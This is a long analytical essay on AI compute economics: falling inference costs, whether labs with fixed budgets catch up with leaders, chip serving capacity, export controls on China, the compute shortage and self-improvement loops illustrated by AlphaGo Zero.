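The cost has to fall 100-fold, from $50,000 to $500. That takes two years if it falls 10-fold a year and 2.9 years if it falls 5-fold a year. A rival that could spend $5,000 would wait half as long in either case.

The table applies the same calculation to each estimate. The estimates measure different things, so the rows show how much the answer depends on the method.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Fall per year | Time to fall 100-fold |
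|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Average token, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | A given test score | 4.6 to 4.7 times | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A given capability, roughly | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | A given test score | 5.3 to 11.7 times | 1.9 to 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | A given test score, cheapest model | 13 times | 1.8 years |
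| Ruiloba Portilla, median | A given index score | 73 times | 1.1 years |

The wait could be shorter for a new capability, because costs tend to fall fastest at the start. If the decline slowed evenly from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, as in Epoch AI's averages, the cost would reach $500 after about 16 months.

These figures all assume that the rival shares the progress. A rival that gained only from better chips, with costs falling 30% a year, would wait about 13 years. The rival may also start from a higher cost. If it trained its model with a tenth of the leader's compute and so needed 14 times as many tokens, as Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest, the same result could cost it $700,000 at first. It would then wait 3.1 years if costs fell 10-fold a year, or 4.5 years if they fell 5-fold. The wait might be shorter if its smaller model's tokens were cheaper.

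The cost also doesn't fall smoothly. Tom's Hardware reports that costs on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A rival could make no progress on cost for a year and then get most of the saving from a single new model.

### Why the newest result stays out of reach

The calculation gives an upper limit on how long the leader can be the only lab with a particular result. It doesn't limit the gap between the two labs, because the leader moves on to harder tasks while the rival waits. Suppose the leader achieves something new for $50,000 every year and costs fall tenfold each year. After two years the rival can afford the first result, but the leader has achieved two more. The rival stays two years behind for as long as this continues, although it eventually matches each of the leader's results.

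The delay grows if the leader raises its budget faster than the rival does. If the leader's budget triples each year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, its best result three years from now would cost $1.35 million. A rival still limited to $500 would need another 3.4 years to afford the same result. If the rival's budget also tripled each year, the delay would stay at about 1.4 years, because its budget would grow while the cost fell. The gap must eventually close on any test with a maximum score. Whether it closes when budgets are fixed is a theoretical question about catching up.

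How much a two-year delay matters depends on the work. A company that needs a thousand routine software repairs a month can use an older capability for most of them and pay far less. But if the leader spends the $50,000 to be first to prove a theorem or find a security flaw, the rival gains little from repeating the work for $500 after the leader has published the proof or the software's owner has fixed the flaw.

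## Whether fixed budgets catch up in theory

Falling costs let a developer with a fixed budget eventually reach each of the leader's results, but the leader keeps improving. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson predict that "meek" models, those trained or run on a limited budget, will still approach the best models in performance in the long run. A 2026 sequel by an overlapping group limits the claim to certain ways of measuring performance.

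### The convergence model

The argument starts from a model's average loss per token of human text, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct next tokens. Earlier studies found that loss falls as a power of training compute C:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀.

Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by 30%, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

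Two developers start with the same $1,000 training budget, enough for about 10^20 operations. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Only the leader increases its spending, by a factor of 3.57 a year. That figure comes from the fivefold yearly growth in the compute used to train leading models between 2010 and 2022, divided by the hardware gain. After t years the gap in loss is

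gap(t) = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α),

where C₀ is the compute both could afford at the start, g_a is the yearly factor for algorithms, g_h for hardware and g_i for the leader's investment.

The first term is the removable loss of the developer on a fixed budget, and the second is the leader's. The gap is zero at the start because the budgets are equal. It tends to zero in the end because both terms do. In between it has a single peak, at

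t = ln[ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h)] / (α·ln g_i).

With these values, effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.37 and 2.64, their ratio is 1.93, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.658. The denominator is 0.155 times the difference between the first two logarithms, or 0.155 × 1.27 = 0.197, so the gap peaks after 3.3 years.

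| Years since budgets were equal | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Year in which $1,000 buys the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 9.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 19.3 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 38.6 |

When the gap is widest, the leader's model typically gives the correct next token about 22% more probability. By year 20, it gives about 1% more.

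The last column of the table shows that the leader's advantage in time keeps growing. The developer on a fixed budget needs 11 months to match the leader's year-one result, 4.7 years to match its year-five result, and more than nine years to match its year-ten result. Jayson Lynch told MIT's Sloan business school that people can't expect the largest models to stay much more powerful for long. On these assumptions that is true of loss, where the gap shrinks, but anyone who needs a model as good as the leader's current one faces a longer wait each year.

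The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula for the peak, so it affects only the year from which the time to the peak is counted. A $1,000 training run was state of the art in 2017, which puts the peak around 2020. For GPT-2, which cost OpenAI perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak in the early to mid 2020s. The exponent matters more, since with an older estimate of 0.057 the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

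A small gap in loss also doesn't make two models interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer, allowed a 5% chance of error, needs 2.65 tokens of text divided by the gap to tell which model predicts better. That is about 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year ten and 220, the length of a long paragraph, in year 20. Real readers would need much more.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

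Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had earlier described the same forces without a formula for the gap. As compute becomes more productive, more developers can reach a given level of performance, and every developer can reach a higher one. On their account, large spenders keep their advantage unless performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve performance very little. The application can also set the ceiling, as when a voice-controlled device accepts a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from recognising rare words.

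The 2026 sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, makes this exact. Fogelson and colleagues take any measure P(C) that never falls as compute grows. The leader's effective compute grows b-fold a year and the other developer's a-fold, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. They call the measure "meek" if

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t grows,

for every such a and b and every starting point C₀. Otherwise it is "mighty".

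A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers approach the same limit and the leader just gets there sooner. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided that its growth is reasonably regular. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t·log b + log C₀ and t·log a + log C₀, and their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again therefore gives a difference that approaches a constant, about 0.66 with the growth rates above. A measure that grows faster than log log C leaves a gap that lasts or widens.

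Starting from 10^20 operations, raising log log C by one takes about 10^54 operations. A useful measure without a ceiling will almost certainly grow faster than log log C, so in practice the question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

The same abilities can produce a narrowing gap in test scores and a widening gap in task length. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, independently of the others, it finishes an n-step task with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose Alder fails on 0.1% of steps and Birch on 1%. On a test of ten-step tasks, Alder scores 99% and Birch 90%, and their longest tasks are about 690 and 69 steps. Some years later, Alder fails on 0.001% of steps and Birch on 0.1%. Their test scores are now 99.99% and 99%, but their longest tasks are about 69,000 and 690 steps.

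Fogelson and colleagues apply the idea to figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. They assume that this length doubles every seven months for the leader, and that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants give these values:

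| Years after the start | Task length, leader | Task length, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks the gap peaks at about 34 points and then nearly disappears, but it grows every year when measured in task length. The researchers call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and extending the trend to 14,000 hours of work goes far beyond anything METR has tested.

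Which measure matters depends on the customer. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours wants the agent to work correctly for that long, and will eventually see little difference between the models. One who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the leading lab's model. The return on ever larger training runs therefore depends on how many customers are like the second engineer.

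In chess, small compute budgets have already caught up with large ones at beating humans. A player's strength can be written as a number γ, where one player beats another with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The Elo rating is a logarithmic version of γ. In several board games, strength has risen as a power of compute, and the formula has no upper limit. But the chance of beating a particular opponent can't exceed 100%, so a cheap phone and a supercomputer are now equally good against the human world champion. When the two machines play each other, the supercomputer's extra strength still matters, unless both play so well that every game ends in a draw.

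### Extending the argument to inference

Gundlach and colleagues model inference in two ways. The first assumes, following Villalobos and Atkinson, that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Inference then has the same diminishing returns as training, and the gap closes in the same way. A less favourable exchange rate changes the timing but not the long-run result. For example, replacing a factor of ten in training compute may take 14 to 30 times more inference compute.

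Their second version concerns a customer who pays a fixed price per token. From price trends, they assume that the size of model this customer can run grows ninefold a year. Under the scaling law, training compute grows with the square of model size, so ninefold growth in size corresponds to 81-fold growth in compute. Algorithmic progress raises that to about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader, so the customer can run the leader's best model within a few years.

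This helps the leader's customers more than its rivals, because someone still has to train the large model and sell access to it. The calculation also assumes a single quick answer to each question, which leaves out inference scaling. A check against public scores gave mixed results. Cheap models converged quickly on the best ones when models were grouped by price, but the gap looked constant or growing when they were grouped by number of parameters.

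Fogelson and colleagues consider two equally well-trained models, where one developer's inference budget per task grows faster than the other's. With k attempts and a reliable checker, the pass rate follows log(pass rate) ≈ a·k^b. Because the pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap in accuracy closes.

This example uses the invented values from earlier, a = −2 and b = −0.3. Both labs begin with ten attempts per problem, and each year Alder makes a hundred times as many as the year before and Birch ten times as many. After one year Alder solves 78% of problems and Birch 61%. After four years they solve 99.6% and 94%. The gap in scores narrows, but Birch fails 1.8 times as often as Alder after the first year and 15 times as often after the fourth. The gap therefore keeps widening when measured in "nines" of reliability, which count how many times errors have fallen by a factor of ten. That would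 matter to a hospital that needs 99.99% reliability, but not to a student checking homework.

The success rate keeps gaining nines only if extra attempts keep solving problems. On real tests, some problems remain unsolved however many attempts are made, so the failure rate stops falling and both measures converge. Fogelson and colleagues cite similar evidence on measures that have no ceiling in principle. In board games, ratings level off as programs use more compute per move, and Ord found sharply diminishing returns from extra inference on METR's task lengths. On this evidence, a larger inference budget alone is a weaker basis for a lasting lead than a better-trained model.

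Leading labs increase both, and Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens to the gap when training and inference budgets grow together, because nobody has an established law for the combination. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, propose one. Their formula, with its own fitted constants, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. Training costs about 6·N·D operations, and each token served costs 2·N·k. For the same inference budget, a model with 70 billion parameters can make one attempt and a model with 7 billion can make ten. They found that a developer who plans on many attempts should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual rules recommend, and models they trained this way did perform better.

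Every term in the formula except E shrinks towards zero as the budgets grow. The loss therefore approaches E, and the gap should close even if the leader raises both budgets. The evidence for this is thin, because all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the test tasks were simple. The formula also adds the terms separately, so training has no effect on how much an extra attempt helps. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which training makes further attempts more productive, up to a point. If real models behave that way, a lab that increases both budgets gains more than the sum of what each increase would bring alone, and its lead on a bounded test would probably take longer to disappear.

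The other open question is what a lab earns if it uses a growing inference budget to do more tasks while spending the same amount on each. Accuracy on a task has a ceiling, but a lab can keep adding tasks until customers run out of work they will pay for. Fogelson and colleagues consider this a question for economists and expect the answer to differ between fields.

### What the argument takes for granted

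In the model, every developer gets the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. But Mertens and colleagues' estimates of developers' private advantages suggest that some techniques stay secret. Pilz and colleagues note that unpublished methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. They add that companies such as Google and Amazon design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than outside customers pay.

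If slower sharing meant that the developer on a fixed budget gained only 1.4-fold a year from algorithms instead of 2.8-fold, the gap would peak after 4.5 years at about 0.40, twice the original height, and would still be 0.29 in year ten. It would eventually close, but the delay could outlast the products in question.

The leader's spending can't grow forever either, since by year 20 of the worked example it would be about as large as the annual output of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues found that halting the growth after five years has little effect on the gap in loss. With their main values, the year-ten gap would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. The lag in time would stop growing at about 4.7 years, the time shared progress takes to make up for a 580-fold difference in budget. If growth slows but continues indefinitely, the division between meek and mighty measures stays the same,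 though convergence takes longer. Fogelson and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether revenue keeps pace with spending, as it had when they wrote.

Even where the gap eventually closes completely, it first widens, and this widening may last several years for a rival that has just fallen behind. Catching up takes longer on harder tasks. When Gundlach and colleagues required several correct answers in a row on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the leader's advantage lasted longer than when one correct answer was enough.

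The most important assumption for reasoning models is that training consists of predicting human text. Returns diminish because only a limited number of abilities help with this. With RL or self-generated data, a model can learn skills that human text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusions hold in that case. They also point out that loss can hide an important skill. For example, arithmetic appears in a small share of text, so mastering it lowers a model's average loss only slightly. Inference scaling depends heavily on RL, so the loss curve is indirect evidence about it at best.

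### Contests decided by rank

In some contests only rank matters. For example, a government may give a contract to whichever model scores highest and nothing to the runner-up. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their framework can't represent such contests, because the reward depends on several developers' performance at once. In their model the leader is always slightly ahead, so it could win every such contract even as the gap in score approaches zero.

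How often the leader wins depends on how well the contest detects small differences. Suppose a buyer gives two models 100 tasks and chooses the one with fewer failures. If the leader fails 0.1% of tasks and its rival 1%, the leader wins about 60% of the time and the two tie about 37% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the leader almost always wins. If both failure rates then fell tenfold, the 100-task contest would be a tie about 90% of the time, and the buyer would have to set harder tasks or decide on price.

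A weaker model is less likely to match a stronger one when they compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automated trading, where a slightly faster trader can capture the profit, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. An opponent can also search for situations the weaker model handles badly, so a small average difference can decide most encounters. The advantage may fade if both sides approach perfect play, as some board-game programs do, but markets and lawsuits have no known perfect strategy.

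In a contest of this kind, a lab benefits from a lead only while it stays ahead. In the model, a developer on a fixed budget never overtakes the leader, but another lab with a fast-growing budget could, and a small increase in compute might be enough for that lab to win the whole prize.

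## Who has the chips to run models at scale

The theory of catching up compares how much two developers can spend on each task, but not how many tasks each can run at that budget. That number depends on how many chips a developer has and how well those chips suit inference.

### Peak performance and volume

Serving capacity is the amount of inference that a lab's chips can deliver at once. If a fleet delivers F units of compute per second and each running task uses c of them, the number of tasks it can run at the same time is

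N = F / c.

Ord's figure follows directly, since a hundredfold increase in c leaves 1% as many tasks.

Suppose one lab, Alder, has enough chips to run 1.4 million ordinary tasks at once, and another, Birch, has a fourteenth as many chips and can run 100,000. Both then offer a mode that uses 100 times as much compute per task. If each sets aside a tenth of its chips for this mode, Alder can run 1,400 of these tasks at once and Birch can run 100. To match Alder, Birch would need enough chips to run 140,000 ordinary tasks, which is more than it has.

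On a single problem, though, Birch can spend as much as Alder. Epoch AI's attempts on open Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra cost more than $220,000, which is unusually high for a benchmark. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $220,000 would rent 110,000 chip-hours, which a lab with 80,000 chips could supply in under an hour and a half. A lab with a small fleet can usually match a rival's record on a few hard problems if its model is good enough.

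A lab can also run the same number of tasks and let each take longer. Ord starts from estimates by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the chips needed to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If inference per task rose a hundredfold, those chips could run tens of thousands of copies at that speed, or millions of copies working no faster than a person.

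### What limits serving capacity

Serving capacity depends on memory and the links between chips, as well as the number of chips and their speed at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 500 GB of memory. Each chip has about 186 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, so the operator has to spread the model over several chips. These chips exchange results while they work, so slow links would delay the whole rack.

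A request goes through two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store the results in a cache, and arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do this. In decoding, the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights and the cache from memory for every token, so memory speed is usually the limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

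Operators save memory traffic by batching, which means serving many customers together so that the chips read the weights once for all of them. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified model gives the time to serve B customers, in milliseconds, as

time = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B).

When a rack serves B customers at once, the arithmetic takes 1.5·B milliseconds. The memory traffic includes 869 milliseconds to read the weights 1,000 times, however many customers there are. With 100 customers, the rack takes 0.92 seconds and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 customers, it takes 1.3 seconds and produces about 667,000 tokens a second. Above 869 customers, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more slows every reply without raising total output.

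In this example, a lab that can fill only 100 places per rack pays about six times as much per token as one that fills 869. A lab with heavy traffic can more easily keep its batches full, but its customers also tend to arrive at the same hours. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak times and encouraged off-peak use.

Real racks produce fewer tokens than this. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which is nearly identical to the model it assumed, and estimated that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The second figure includes time lost on the links between chips. These corrections, with a small allowance for delays at each step, cut the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

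Long prompts reduce capacity much further. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could generate 20 billion tokens a second from a Kimi-sized model if prompts were 8,000 tokens long. At 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents, the figure fell to 6 billion, and at 128,000 it fell to 500 million. An agent that works for hours therefore uses more capacity both because it writes more tokens and because each token takes more compute as its context grows.

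That record also takes up memory. The cache for an 8,000-token prompt is about 280 MB, so one for 128,000 tokens would be about 4.5 GB. *AgentX InferenceXv3*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks inference hardware, describes how long conversations fill the HBM, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory and fetch it back efficiently. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic, memory speed and memory capacity they need, and argues that large operators will have to combine different kinds of hardware. A firm with a large, varied fleet of chips can match the hardware to the job more easily than one that rents whatever is available.

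Data centres need electricity too. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

### Measuring chips by the agents they can serve

Analysts usually compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out the limits set by memory and communication between chips. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for these limits as well as arithmetic speed and estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once.

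Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the index to estimate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for peak arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and of 2026, and the 90% range for agent capacity growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times. Each request in the calculation has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than its arithmetic speed suggests. Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity but only 50% of its peak arithmetic.

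A lab with the newest chips is therefore further ahead in serving agents than a comparison of arithmetic speed shows. How much further is uncertain because the index ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure. Epoch AI also expects growth in agents served per chip to slow. It estimates that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will serve about 2.2 times as many as the GB300, compared with an eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

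### Who uses the most compute

Most published estimates of labs' computing capacity still rely on chips' peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover all the chips a lab used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

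| Lab | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is a guess. OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because OpenAI is the only one of these labs that has disclosed its power capacity over time. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so Epoch AI estimates that its computing power quadrupled each year. Only about half of the compute OpenAI used in 2025 went to serving customers, and the rest went to research and training.

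Anthropic has been closing the spending gap with OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, so the two are now fairly close. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because a lab that needs chips quickly may pay more for them.

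Owning the chips doesn't guarantee a company customers or the best model. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor whose models are in greater demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

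### China's chips and the export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate counts chips by location, so it leaves out any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

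Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and drew 170 megawatts. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while OpenAI's fleet had about 920 at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's chips therefore seem to need roughly twice as much electricity as those in OpenAI's fleet for the same peak arithmetic.

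Memory limits Huawei even more than electricity does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates put Nvidia's compute output at about 200 times Huawei's. In 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times as Chinese factories make more HBM, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

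The software for Chinese chips is also weaker. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented. The paper forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will use domestic ones at extra cost when they have to. The weaker software may matter less for inference, because engineers can tune it for one finished model and then run that model many times.

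Loosening export controls could greatly increase China's AI compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so by that measure three million would equal the compute OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025.

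Smuggling probably adds much less. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could have other causes, and it covers only one route. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion.

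Ord expects export controls to be less effective if progress depends on inference, because inference can run in many smaller data centres. He is probably right about small numbers of very expensive tasks, which a modest cluster can run. The controls should do more to limit how many customers a lab can serve. A Chinese lab that wants to offer a long-running agent to tens of millions of customers needs a large total number of chips, even if they are spread across many data centres, and the estimates suggest that China doesn't have them.

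### The compute shortage

American labs also have trouble getting enough chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Epoch AI also estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve, for a model of fixed size and prompts of fixed length, was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while its measures of demand were growing about tenfold. If both rates continued, demand would rise almost threefold relative to supply each year, and even a tenfold surplus of supply would disappear in just over two years. Li's later estimate of supply growth is higher, at 4.6-fold a year, probably because his workload has longer prompts and so favours the newest chips, but it is still less than half the growth in demand.

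The demand estimates in this comparison are weak because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, but most of those are probably input tokens, and small models may handle much of the traffic. Epoch AI instead estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI. At those rates, engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply 20 billion with short prompts, but only 500 million with the longest ones.

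Both kinds of estimate suggest that shortages will affect long agent runs first. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive, and expects companies to reserve them for valuable work such as coding while most people use smaller ones. That would widen the gap between what a lab's best model can do and what most of its customers get.

Epoch AI has also estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models. The lower figure is roughly one agent for each of the world's 30 million or so software engineers. If every task used 100 agents in parallel, the same memory would support only 330,000 to 1.7 million tasks at once. With efficient open models, the number of agents would be far higher, with an upper bound of nearly 2 billion (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

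### Ways around a small fleet

A lab with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by using more efficient models. By Epoch AI's upper-bound estimates, the same chips could run about 12 times as many agents with efficient models as with frontier models. This nearly offsets a fourteenfold difference in chips, but only for tasks that the efficient models can do. If the leader also uses efficient models, it again has 14 times the capacity, so efficiency helps the rival run a useful number of agents but doesn't close the gap.

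The rival can also let others supply the chips. Any cloud company can serve an open-weight model, so a Chinese lab that cannot get enough chips at home may still have its model run in data centres around the world. The leader's chip supply then matters much less to users. The lab itself may gain little, because the companies that own the chips collect most of what users pay for inference, as Teece's account of complementary assets would predict.

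Newcomers can also rent chips, as the leaders do. The five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and work for cloud customers, so a newcomer has to outbid those users. Inference can run at many sites, so a newcomer can combine capacity from several suppliers. For the same reason, China's total supply matters more than its largest site when serving customers, and the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 overstates its disadvantage there.

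New capacity takes a long time to build. Huawei's contractors began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building with AI chips was running in June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI estimates that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. It expects another building, under construction in August 2026, to open in February 2028. Supply can grow faster once the buildings exist. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Google uses many of these chips itself and rents others to customers including Anthropic.

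The leading labs are also reserving future supply. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google to add several gigawatts of capacity, and its recent deals total $517 billion, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Such contracts can run for years, and later rivals have to bid for the remaining supply.

Lenders have financed AI infrastructure before the revenue arrived. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. This shows that investors will lend heavily to one of the leading labs, but it is little evidence of whether they would do the same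 for a lab in fifth or tenth place.

The leaders' growth can't continue at this pace for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their compute could then grow little faster than the total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry's capital spending, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, would have to more than double every year.

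A smaller rival would still have room to grow when the leader's growth slowed. If the leader's fleet slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year, matching the growth in sales of new AI compute since 2024, and a rival with a fourteenth as many chips kept quadrupling its fleet every year, the rival would catch up in about five and a half years. If both grew at the same rate, the leader would still have fourteen times as many chips.

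## Using inference inside the lab

Labs use some of their inference capacity to help build their next models rather than selling all of it. A model can write training data for its successor, write code and design experiments. If each stronger model makes the next one easier to build, a lab that is slightly ahead could pull further ahead with every generation.

### Amplification and distillation

In the simplest version, a lab runs its model with a large inference budget, distils the answers into a new model that needs less compute, then repeats the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the use of the large budget. Several people, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, arrived at the idea independently.

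DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success. It used a neural network that looked at a board position, predicted which moves a strong player would choose and estimated who would win. The network began with random parameters. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it ran a search that called the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue, so it played much better than the network could alone. Training then adjusted the network so that its predictions moved closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network guided the search in the next round.

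After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about professional level.

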